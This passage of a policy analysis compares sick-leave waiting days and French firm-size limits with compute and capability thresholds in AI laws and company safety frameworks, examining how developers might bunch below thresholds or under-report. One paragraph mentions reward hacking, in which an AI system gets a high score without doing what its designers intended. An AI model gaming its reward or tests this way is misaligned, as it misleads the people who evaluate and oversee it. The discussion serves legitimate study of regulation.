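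**Employees want to make up for the lost day's pay.** Someone who thinks the charge is unfair may take an extra day off in return. This contradicts the simple model's assumption that people ignore a cost once they have paid it. Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski point to research on car insurance, where drivers with a higher deductible sometimes report more expensive crashes. If this is why spells lengthen, they should do so immediately, and most where employees resent the rule.

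Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski also mention a 1986 Danish study by Holm and colleagues, which they know through a later Swedish paper. After the waiting day began, spells of one to three days became clearly less common and spells of more than four days somewhat more common. Holm and colleagues suggested that one explanation was the wish for compensation. Their result is more useful than the averages, because a composition effect cannot increase the number of long spells. But it comes third-hand, and the waiting day was not the only rule that changed in April 1983.

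### A developer near a compute threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds set discrete boundaries on risks that mostly vary continuously. A compute threshold can therefore create a notch, where a slightly larger training run brings a new set of duties even though it is only slightly more dangerous.

Suppose a finished model is worth 10 ln(C) million euros to its developer, where C is the number of training operations and ln is the natural logarithm. Each tenfold increase in C then adds about 23 million euros. Crossing a threshold of T operations costs the developer a fixed charge, K, of 2 million euros, and the developer already has enough computing power for a run somewhat larger than T.

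Using all of that computing power, instead of stopping at T, adds 10 ln(C/T) million euros. The developer crosses only if this is more than 2 million euros, so C must be more than e^0.2, or about 1.22, times T. If T is 10^25 operations, a developer planning 1.1 × 10^25 would gain only about 1 million euros by crossing and so stops at the threshold, while one planning 1.5 × 10^25 would gain about 4 million and crosses.

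This calculation treats computing power as free. A developer that pays for each operation plans to stop where the last one is barely worth its price, so cutting the run back loses some value but also saves money. With the same K, developers planning runs of up to about 2.03 times T now stop at the threshold.

The result is even more sensitive to the value of the model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the total investment in a model at 234 million euros for 10^25 operations and about 2 billion for 10^26. It estimated compliance costs at 0.42 per cent of the smaller figure, or about 1 million euros. These figures are only a rough guide because the analysis used a draft of the AI Act. They suggest that 2 million euros is a reasonable size for K, but that 10 ln(C) is far too low a value for a leading developer's model, since it implies that developers spend an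 extra 1.76 billion euros on a tenfold larger run to gain only 23 million.

The 10 in the formula would have to be about 760 to justify that investment. The range in which developers stop would then shrink from 22 per cent above T to about 0.3 per cent, or to about 8 per cent if they pay for each operation. Paperwork and testing alone should therefore cause little bunching among the richest companies. The range would be wider only if K were larger, perhaps because the rule delays a release by months, or if the developer expected to earn much less from its model.

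The logarithm is an assumption too, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) describes an experiment in which translators worked with AI models of different sizes. Their earnings rose by 19 cents a minute, from an average of $1.18, for each tenfold increase in training compute. A logarithm implies a fixed gain of this kind. A 2025 follow-up, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, covered consulting, data analysis and management. Its estimate for total earnings per minute was also positive, but the standard error was almost as large as the estimate. Both studies measure users' productivity, which is only loosely related to a developer's revenue.

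A steady supply of models just above T would be evidence against the calculation, at least for developers that know the rule and can choose the size of their runs. Finding no models there would be much weaker evidence for it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If 15 models were spread evenly over such a range on a logarithmic scale, only about 1.3 would fall between T and 1.22 T, and the chance of finding none there would be roughly one in four even if every developer ignored the threshold. A gap up to 2.03 T would be much stronger evidence, since the probability of it arising by chance would be below half a per cent.

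Above the threshold, the charge most closely resembles the waiting day. Once a developer has paid K, it can increase a run from 1.3 T to 3 T at no further charge under the rule, unless the run crosses another threshold. As with the second sick day, this does not make a larger run more attractive than before. The average size of runs above T would still rise, because runs that would have been slightly above T would now be below it.

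A charge for each model could give developers a reason to train larger ones, much as workers could extend a sick spell to avoid risking a second waiting day. A company planning two models slightly above T would pay K twice, but only once if it combined them into one larger model.

Developers may also bunch at a minimum safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer, which does some safety work on an AI system, and a specialist, which adapts the system and does more. If the legal minimum is slightly below the safety level they would have reached without regulation, the final system can end up less safe, because the general-purpose developer can cut its own work and the specialist must still bring the system up to the minimum. A minimum at or above that unregulated level cannot have this effect. The effect also requires that the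 two developers do just enough to comply, so a system that stays well above the minimum would be evidence against it.

### Measured and unmeasured work

So far the developer has chosen only the size of the training run. A safety team also has to divide its time between many tasks, and a rule usually measures only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this problem for employers and workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so the teacher may spend less time on those and more on basic skills.

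In their model, the agent (here the teacher) divides effort between tasks, and the principal (the school) rewards what it can measure. Suppose another hour on basic skills is worth 10 to the school but takes half an hour away from creative work worth 8 an hour. Leaving aside the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay, the best reward for that extra hour is 10 − (0.5 × 8) = 6. If creative work were worth more than 20 an hour, the school would do best to discourage extra time on basic skills.

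Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works. If the job is worthless without care and the contractor can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed will lead the contractor to stop taking care altogether. A fixed fee works better, provided that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

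Rewarding a measured task draws effort towards it, and charging for it pushes effort away. An AI safety framework that gives a company credit for passing specified tests may therefore draw staff away from risks that nobody has written a test for. A rule that adds duties according to training compute may lead developers to improve their models in ways the compute count leaves out, such as using better data.

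Researchers have also applied the idea with the AI system itself as the agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) warns that training a system only on the measurable part of a job may make it worse at the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the economic model to explain reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

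All this depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same effort. If they support each other, rewarding the measured task also increases the unmeasured one. For example, a team that builds good tools for biology tests might find it easier to investigate other dangers with them. To find out which is true, an outsider would need to check the unmeasured work later, perhaps through an unannounced audit. If that work held steady or improved as the official tests expanded, the multitask explanation would be wrong for that company.

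## Studies of waiting days abroad and of size limits on firms

If employees simply weigh a day's pay against a day at home, a waiting day should remove some short sick spells and lengthen none. Researchers in Sweden, France and the Czech Republic have tested this with much better data than the Danish parliament had. They disagree about the effect on long spells, and several of their results suggest that some of the missing sick leave was still taken but was recorded as something else or not reported.

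### Sweden's 1987 reform

On 1 December 1987, Sweden abolished its waiting day and raised benefits for absences of up to 14 days. Central government staff gained nothing, because they already received 92 per cent of their pay from the first day. Pettersson-Lidbom and Skogman Thoursie therefore used them as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences design. They subtracted the change in absence among central government staff from the change among all other workers, so that a flu winter affecting both groups would cancel out.

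The data came from a register sample of about 3.3 per cent of the population, with the start and end dates of every sick spell from 1986 to 1991. The final sample had between 124,000 and 132,000 employees, depending on the year.

Before the reform, 16.4 per cent of the affected workers started a sick spell in an average month. The reform raised that share by 1.8 percentage points, or 11 per cent. Spells of one to seven days became more common, while those of eight to about fifty days became less common. Total absence fell by about 0.7 days per worker per year, from 19.3 days.

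A composition effect cannot explain the fall in total days, because extra short spells can only add to the total. Some longer spells must have become shorter or disappeared. But the fall is small and not very certain. It is statistically significant at the 3 per cent level in monthly data and only at the 15 per cent level in yearly data.

The higher benefits may also explain part of the fall. They applied only to absences of up to 14 days, which may have given some employees a reason to return within two weeks.

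The 11 per cent rise in spells may partly consist of absences that had always happened but went unrecorded before the reform. A one-day illness earned no benefit then, so employees had little reason to report it to the insurance office. The Danish ministry had suspected in 1983 that Sweden's statistics missed one-day spells for this reason. Better reporting would not explain why longer spells became rarer.

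Men started 14 per cent more spells and women 8 per cent more, but total days fell by 1.5 per cent for men and 5.6 per cent for women. Pettersson-Lidbom and Skogman Thoursie suggest that the difference arose because more women worked in care jobs, where staff must stay at home even with a slight cold. A waiting day would then make several short absences especially expensive for them.

Detecting the effect required the comparison group, because monthly absence varied so much that a graph of the affected workers alone shows no clear change in December 1987. The Danish politicians who argued over simple before-and-after figures could easily have missed an effect of this size, or seen one that wasn't there.

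Sweden brought the waiting day back in 1993. Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski, in *Le jour de carence dans la fonction publique de l'État* (2017), cite a case study of the Swedish postal service, whose staff then took fewer spells of sick leave but more that lasted over 15 days. This is the reverse of the 1987 pattern, although the evidence comes from a single employer.

### Doctor's certificates in Sweden

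Swedish employees could take seven days of sick leave before they needed a doctor's certificate. In the second half of 1988, the insurance offices in Jämtland county and the city of Gothenburg tested a later deadline. About 148,000 people born on even dates could wait 14 days, while about 154,000 born on odd dates kept the usual seven.

Hesselius, Johansson and Larsson (2006), in *Hur påverkar kravet på läkarintyg sjukfrånvaron*, found that a later deadline for a doctor's certificate lengthened the average spell from 11.86 to 12.64 days. The number of spells didn't change, so a different mix of spells is unlikely to explain the increase. People tended to return to work just before they needed a certificate, on day seven in one group and day fourteen in the other. The rule must have caused this bunching in time, because people's deadlines depended on their birth dates, which have nothing to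 do with how long an illness lasts.

The experiment had similar effects whether it tightened the rule or loosened it. It loosened the rule for half the people in Gothenburg and tightened it for half in Jämtland, where everyone had been under a 14-day rule since January 1987.

The insurance offices had hoped that people who rested for longer would relapse less often. Hesselius and colleagues found no difference in new spells during or after the experiment. This is some evidence against the Danish argument that returning to work too early makes people ill for longer, but the test is weak because the average difference in rest was less than a day.

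In Gothenburg, the later deadline also added about 29 million kronor in benefit payments but saved at most 4.9 million on doctor's appointments.

Getting a certificate takes the employee some effort and requires someone else's judgement. In that respect, it is more like the duties above an AI threshold than losing a day's pay is.

Swedish insurance offices could also demand a certificate from the first day if a person had taken at least six short spells in a year without one. Mikaelsson (1984), in *Förstadagsintyg och sjukskrivningsbeteende*, followed 150 people in Linköping who faced this demand for a year and 151 whom the office had excused. In the certificate group, recorded spells fell by 60 per cent from an average of 8.8 a year, and their average length more than doubled.

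Spells in the excused group also fell, by 40 per cent. Everyone in the study had qualified by having an unusually bad year, so most would probably have had a better year next anyway. The groups also differed. The office tended to excuse people with a chronic illness, and the people it did not excuse were younger and more often unemployed.

Mikaelsson's most useful result came from comparing the insurance office's records with employers'. Employees in the certificate group reported about one spell in three to their employer but not to the insurance office, giving up their benefit rather than getting a certificate. The excused group showed no such increase.

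Missing spells could account for the whole difference between the groups. A fall of 60 per cent leaves about 3.5 recorded spells a year in the certificate group. If a third of the group's spells were missing from the record, the true number would be about 5.3, slightly more than the 4.8 in the excused group. The missing spells were probably short, which would also have raised the recorded average length. However, the one-third figure is rough, because Mikaelsson checked employers' records for only a random sixth of some participants, at most about 25 people per group.

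A later study, *Upprepade korta sjukfall och ledighet för vård av barn* (Mikaelsson and Leijon, 1986), tested directly for relabelling. Mikaelsson and Leijon took 298 people whom the insurance office had decided to put under the first-day rule and excused half of them by lot. They checked whether parents under the rule took more leave to care for sick children, as Pia Kjærsgaard claimed Danish parents were doing. This leave fell from 8.3 to 6.4 days per child in the group under the rule, and it also fell in the excused group. But only 29 people in one group and 20 in the other had children under 12, so Mikaelsson and Leijon rightly drew no firm conclusion.

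### France: two studies that disagree

The clearest separate evidence on short and long absences comes from France. Its central civil service had a waiting day in 2012 and 2013, and again from January 2018. Researchers at Insee, the national statistics office, have studied it with two kinds of data.

Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski used a labour force survey that contacts more than 100,000 people each quarter. They found no change in the overall share of civil servants absent through illness in a given week. They estimated that two-day absences fell by more than half, absences of a week to three months rose by 25 per cent, and one-day absences stayed the same.

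More staff are on long absences than on two-day absences in a given week, so a smaller percentage change in long absences can affect more people. In 2014, the first year after the rule ended, 0.31 per cent of central civil servants were absent for two days in a given week and 1.39 per cent were on an absence of a week to three months. At those rates, halving the two-day absences lowers the share of staff absent by about 0.15 percentage points, while a 25 per cent rise in the long ones raises it by about 0.35.

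But the survey measured the length of absences inconsistently. If people had worked at all during the survey week, the interviewer recorded only the days they missed that week. An illness from Thursday to the following Tuesday counted as a two-day absence, whichever week the survey asked about. People who had not worked at all that week gave the total length they expected their absence to be. Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski acknowledge that this ruled out a proper analysis of durations.

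The civil service directorate reported the same pattern after the waiting day returned in 2018. It found fewer absences of under four days, more lasting a week to three months, and no significant fall overall, according to the public administration magazine Acteurs publics (2020). The directorate was updating the earlier Insee results, so its findings may share their weaknesses.

In July 2024, Insee's *Quel est l'effet du « jour de carence » sur les absences pour maladie* reached a different conclusion about long absences. It used administrative records on about 880,000 state education staff a year, mostly teachers, from 2006 to 2019. The waiting day cut the number of sick spells by 23 per cent and the number of sick days by 5 per cent. Short spells fell most, and no length of spell became more common.

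| Length of absence | Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski: survey of central civil servants | Insee 2024: records of education staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | No change | −44% |
| 2 days | Down by more than 50% | −26% |
| A week to three months | +25% | −4% for 8 to 14 days; −1% for 15 days to three months |
| All absences | No significant change in the share absent in a given week | −23% of spells; −5% of days |

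The education results fit the simple model of a first-day charge almost perfectly. They also show how large a composition effect can be. With 23 per cent fewer spells and 5 per cent fewer days, the average spell becomes about 23 per cent longer. A politician who saw only that average could have wrongly concluded that long absences had increased.

The two studies probably differ on one-day absences because they counted different things. The education records include only official sick leave, so they miss a day off in lieu taken because of a migraine, which the survey can include. Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski suggest that one-day absences did not fall in their survey because people switched from sick leave to other kinds of leave. If so, part of the 44 per cent fall among education staff could also be due to staff taking other leave when ill. But teachers may have less freedom to take a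 day off during term, and some may have gone to work ill instead.

The conflicting findings on long absences are harder to explain. Few people could pass off a two-month illness as holiday, so relabelling is unlikely to be the reason. Education staff make up about 37 per cent of the state civil service. If their long absences didn't rise, those of other civil servants would have had to rise by about 40 per cent to produce an average increase of 25 per cent, which seems a lot for the loss of one day's pay.

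The education study has the better data on long absences, since it covers almost all the staff and has exact dates. Its weakness is that it has no outside comparison group. Its main estimate compares years with and without the waiting day and assumes that absence would otherwise have followed a smooth trend. As a check, the researchers compared the weeks around 1 January in years when the rule changed with the same weeks in other years, and got very similar results. On balance, the 25 per cent rise looks doubtful, though a smaller rise among some groups of civil servants remains possible.

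Evidence from the French private sector is inconclusive. Social security there pays nothing for the first three days, but many employers cover them. Health ministry statisticians, cited in a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that employees with this cover were no more likely than those without it to be absent in a given year, and took less sick leave in total. Employers that provide the cover may also offer better working conditions, so the cover may not be the cause.

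A study that Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski cite partly avoids this problem. It followed employees who moved for work to Alsace-Moselle, where the local insurance scheme has no waiting day. They took sick leave more often after the move, but their total days of leave per year did not rise significantly.

### The Czech Republic: less sick leave, more of other leave

Czech employees used to receive 25 per cent of their reference pay for the first three days of illness. The government cut this to zero in January 2008. The Constitutional Court restored the old benefits in mid-2008, and a revised law removed them again from January 2009. From then on, employers had to pay the benefits for days 4 to 14.

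In *What if they take it all?*, Pertold studied payroll data on about 900,000 private-sector workers per quarter from 2006 to 2010. Average sickness absence was 37 per cent lower in the two years after January 2008 than in the two years before, but much of that fall continued an earlier trend. After allowing for the trend and the seasons, Pertold estimated that the reform reduced absence by 15 per cent.

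The Czech rules changed for the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected Czech workers for comparison. A rough comparison with Slovakia, which kept paying for the first three days, gave a fall of about 25 per cent. The 2009 recession may have contributed, since people who fear for their jobs often avoid calling in sick. The period counted as "after" the reform also includes the half-year when the old benefits were back in force.

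The percentages are safer to quote than the number of days, because the figures given as days are probably hours. Pertold reports a fall of 2.3 days per worker per quarter, from an average of about 17 before the reform. But only 15 per cent of workers were sick in a given quarter, so each sick worker would have missed about 116 days in a quarter of roughly 91. Grossmann's *Sick Pay and Absence from Work* (2021) shows averages of a similar size from the same earnings survey and labels them as hours.

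Grossmann also asked what happened to employees' other leave. His data listed sick leave, paid leave and unpaid leave separately and covered more than a million employees per quarter from 2005 to 2012. He compared counties with more and fewer weeks of flu epidemic, before and after the reform. A flu outbreak gives people a real need to stay home, and Grossmann assumed it does not encourage healthy people to skip work.

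For each extra week of epidemic among adults, the reform reduced sick leave by 6.7 days per infected employee. Paid leave rose by 1.6 days and unpaid leave by 2.3. Together, these increases replaced less than 60 per cent of the lost sick leave, although Grossmann called this almost perfect substitution. The estimates of both increases are also so imprecise that chance could explain them.

He then repeated the analysis with outbreaks among children, because the recorded number of sick adults might depend on how many stay at home. This time sick leave fell by 1.2 days, while paid leave rose by 2.3 days and unpaid leave by 2.1. All three changes were statistically significant, but paid and unpaid leave together now rose by far more than sick leave fell.

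In *Sick pay*, Grossmann and Zapletalová (2022) concluded that total absence stayed practically the same. The evidence for a switch into other leave is fairly good, since both versions point in the same direction, but the size of the switch is very uncertain. The results concern employees exposed to flu, so they don't show the response of people with a bad back or people who had not been ill at all.

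Pertold's and Grossmann's findings are compatible, because Pertold measured only sick leave. IDEA's *The impacts of introducing the waiting period for sick leave* (2018), a summary of his work, describes the result as a 15 per cent reduction in absence from the workplace. This overstates the result, because an employee who uses a day of paid leave to stay home with flu is still absent.

### The rules today

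Sweden still makes employees bear part of the cost of each new sick spell, calculated since 2019 as a deduction from sick pay. The trade union confederation LO has called for Sweden to abolish the deduction, while the employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, has defended it. The Czech Republic abolished its unpaid days from 1 July 2019, and employers now pay for the first three days, as the law-firm network Ius Laboris reported in *Czech Republic* (2019). Czech unions had campaigned for the change, but employers' associations opposed it, partly because of the cost.

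### French firms and the 50-employee limit

Firms resemble AI developers more closely than employees do, because firms plan their size in advance, can get legal advice and often report the number that decides which rules apply to them.

A French company with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the labour ministry detailed information about them. In tax returns, far more firms report 49 employees than 50. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) treats the rules as a one-off cost of reaching 50 employees plus a continuing tax on the payroll.

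Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used a similar model to estimate the cost to the whole economy. Suppose a manager of ability α employs n workers at wage w and produces αf(n). The firm's profit is then:

- αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 workers
- αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

F is a fixed charge, like the pay an employee loses on a waiting day. The factor τ is greater than 1 and raises the cost of every worker, so this second charge grows with the firm. A firm that would have slightly more than 49 workers without the rules does better by staying at 49. A much more productive firm crosses the limit but hires fewer people than it otherwise would.

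Garicano and colleagues estimated these costs from the distribution of firm sizes. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of firms normally falls along a straight line as size increases. In French data from 1995 to 2007, the line bulges just below 50 employees, dips just above, and then continues at a lower level. From that lower level, they calculated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP. French wages do not fall easily, so the extra cost leads to unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 per cent.

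These losses are very large for an estimate based on the shape of a graph. The calculation depends on firms actually staying small, not just reporting that they are, and the size data came from the firms' own tax returns.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues checked those returns in *Do French companies under-report their workforce* (2022). They recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which list every employee's start and end dates. When they used the tax form's definition of size, the average headcount at the end of each quarter, the spike at 49 disappeared.

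They then compared the two numbers firm by firm for 2002 to 2015. Only 10 to 20 per cent of firms declared the right size, so honest mistakes were probably common. But the share that declared too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the limit. Careless counting would not explain why firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, bringing the declared number to 49 each time.

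A false number on the tax form carried little risk, because it did not affect the company's tax bill and inspectors had no reason to check it. Errors in the payroll records, by contrast, could lead to heavy fines. Labour law used another measure, based on full-time equivalents over many months, which was difficult to calculate and not public. A union looking for companies without a works council therefore had to rely on the size companies had declared.

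The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent once their *declared* size passed 49. A company with 55 employees could apparently avoid the works council duty by under-reporting its size as 49, without dismissing anyone.

This under-reporting weakens the estimate of 3.4 per cent of GDP, because a firm that hides six employees has grown without paying the full cost of the rules. Garicano and colleagues considered evasion and reported that their results still held. Askenazy and colleagues say that their findings partly challenge the link between size limits and slower growth, and they urge caution about studies that estimate the cost of the rules by assuming that firms fully obey them. Payroll records are better evidence on whether firms stopped hiring at 49, and they show no sign that firms did. The rules may still be costly for firms that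 comply, and the under-reporting suggests that many managers expected them to be.

For AI, the closest parallel is a compute threshold that is based on the developer's own count. A second record, such as a data centre's log of computing time, could serve the same purpose as the French payroll data.

### Which responses each study can detect

A waiting day or a threshold can lead to a real reduction in the behaviour, a real shift into a neighbouring category, relabelling or non-reporting. No study here had the data to detect all four effects.

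| Study | Responses it can detect | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Pettersson-Lidbom and Skogman Thoursie | A real shift between short and long spells | Illness that people called holiday or did not report |
| Hesselius and colleagues | A real shift in the date of return to work | Whether people returned too early or stayed at home too long |
| Mikaelsson | Non-reporting, by comparing two sets of records | Differences between the groups from the start |
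| Mikaelsson and Leijon | Relabelling as leave for a sick child | Too few parents to find any but a very large effect |
| Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski | A real reduction or shift in absence through illness, whatever the employer called it | Which type of leave people used |
| Insee 2024 | A real shift into longer sick leave | Whether missing short spells meant work or other leave |
| Pertold | A fall in recorded sick leave, from any of the four causes | Which of them caused it |
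| Grossmann | Relabelling as paid or unpaid leave | Absences unrelated to infectious disease |
| Garicano and colleagues | Bunching in declared firm size | Whether firms stayed small or reported false numbers |
| Askenazy and colleagues | Relabelling, and whether firms really stayed small | Workers who did not appear on the payroll |

Real reduction is the hardest response to establish, because even if absence falls under every label, employees may be healthier or may be working while ill. Grossmann looked for signs that sick employees were infecting their colleagues after the Czech reform and found none. For France, Hillion and Maugendre (2023), in *L'effet du « jour de carence » sur les absences pour maladie ordinaire*, compared the health of public and private employees as the rules changed and found no detectable effect on how healthy people felt or on their doctor's visits, prescriptions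 and hospital stays. But their samples were generally too small to detect a change of less than about 4 per cent, and they measured only short-term effects.

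## Where AI laws and company frameworks draw their lines

French firms could report 49 employees partly because they counted their own staff and inspectors had no reason to check the figure. In AI rules, too, it matters what is measured, who measures it and what lies just outside the rule. The text of a rule can show where a developer could save effort by changing category, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

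Current rules set boundaries by four criteria: the amount of compute used in training, what the model can do, the kind of harm (such as biological attacks), and the stage of the model's life (such as its public release). Most rules combine several of these.

### Amount of compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer counts its own training operations. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

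The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A developer that stops its main run at 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning has crossed the threshold. The count excludes the computing power that a finished model uses on each answer, so the easiest way to stay below the threshold is probably to do a smaller training run and give the model longer to answer.

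The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept a compute estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent. In the earlier calculation, a developer with spare computing power and a low-value model would shrink its run to the threshold if the run would otherwise exceed it by up to 22 per cent. Because the accepted margin is wider than that, such a developer might not need to shrink its run at all. If the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 is within the margin and below the threshold, although the developer would have to believe the estimate.

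Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The limit is 10^25 operations for an original trained with 3 × 10^25, and 3 × 10^25 for one trained with 9 × 10^25. In the second case, a company could use three times the Act's compute threshold to modify the model without taking on a provider's duties. The original developer keeps its own duties but may know little about what the other company has done.

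A developer that stays below 10^25 can still end up in the heavier tier, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk at any level of compute. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its results in capability tests and its number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model. The power to designate models weakens the incentive to stop just short of the threshold, provided the Commission finds out what the model can do.

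California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore exceeds only the European threshold. California also counts compute used for fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

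SB 53 has a second threshold, based on revenue. A developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than 500 million dollars in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from qualifying as small by training its models in a subsidiary. But a start-up with billions from investors and few sales stays in the lighter tier.

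The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered distillation, which California's definition doesn't mention. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability for far less compute. The bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than 5 million dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

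### Capability level

Under a company framework, how much a developer gains from a lower test result depends on what the next tier adds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few leading specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose effects would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

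The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the lower threshold, the company plans to maintain its existing protections, which include security controls and automatic filters against dangerous use. At the higher one, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

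The industry recommendation for the higher threshold is much more demanding. It would probably require security at around level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, meaning protection against attackers with the resources of a capable state. Anthropic does not commit to this on its own because it expects that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The notch is therefore much smaller under the company's own plan than under its recommendations. It was larger under earlier versions, which committed the company to pause if it reached a new level without adequate protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

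Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to measure. One way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies the combined effect of compute and better methods by nine each year. Doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, so the factor becomes 9 × 9 = 81. At 1.9 times the normal rate, the factor would be about 65, still below the threshold. To tell the two cases apart, the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help.

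A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could attribute the acceleration to more staff or computing power, but the wording makes this difficult. AI need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the company must count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. The other way to reach the threshold has a clearer cutoff. It requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, so one that could do so at six times the cost would not count.

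OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, uses the High and Critical thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for each model. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 but was still applying this version on 1 September.

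In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. It has three numbered tiers for each of several risks, and some tiers closely match the older thresholds. For example, Tier 3 for cyberattacks describes much the same ability as the older Critical threshold.

OpenAI's newer document contains two safeguards against weak testing. The company treats the best result from a single round of tests as a minimum, since better elicitation could raise it. It also says it has sometimes placed a model above a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model belonged there. The company gains little from weak testing under this practice, because an unclear result puts the model in the higher tier. But OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a rule for every unclear case.

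The choice of baseline also limits switching. OpenAI's Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold similarly uses as its baseline a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the comparison from weakening as other models improve. If the companies compared each model with whatever was available on its release date, every dangerous release would make the next model look less harmful.

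For models under the EU Act, OpenAI also promises to update its safety report if further training materially changes what a model can do. It checks its most capable models for such changes every six months. It won't consider an update necessary at that review if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception could avoid duplicate work, but a developer with frequent releases could use it to leave an old report in place for longer.

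Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, also defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes a stronger security standard for models that people could misuse. The standard combines level 2 of the RAND scale with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminals. The commentary also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google's staff decide whether a model has reached a level, so the easiest way to avoid the extra protection is to find that it has not.

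### Risk domain

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets capability tiers for three of the four risks it names: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. It sets none for the fourth, harmful manipulation, which includes influence campaigns around an election. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

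That may well be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can write. But it leaves manipulation as a neighbouring category with no tier. Suppose testers find that a model is very good at persuading office workers to reveal their passwords. That result counts towards a tier if the company files it under cyberattacks, but not if it files it under manipulation.

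The risks that have tiers also have gaps. OpenAI's tiers for weapons of mass destruction describe biological and chemical threats but no nuclear or radiological ones. OpenAI explains that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that anyone building one would also need fissile material and special equipment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies in principle to energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It started there because AI systems are probably strongest in that field and progress in it could speed up the others.

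Legal definitions of severe harm also have cutoffs. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If criminals used a model to defraud 200,000 people of $10,000 each, whether the $2 billion loss met the definition would depend on whether the frauds counted as one incident or 200,000.

Google DeepMind has drawn this boundary differently from OpenAI. In September 2025 it added a capability level for harmful manipulation, so the same test result could have consequences at only one of the two companies.

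### Stage of use

Many duties begin only when a developer releases a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that this can be too late, because somebody may steal a model once the company has trained it. A company can withdraw a public model or stop its own staff from using it, but ending the training does not remove the risk of theft.

A company can most easily avoid a duty that begins at release by keeping its model for internal use. It can still earn a great deal from a model that only its staff use, especially if the model helps to build the next one. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's duty to notify the Commission also starts early, once a developer knows that a training run will cross the threshold.

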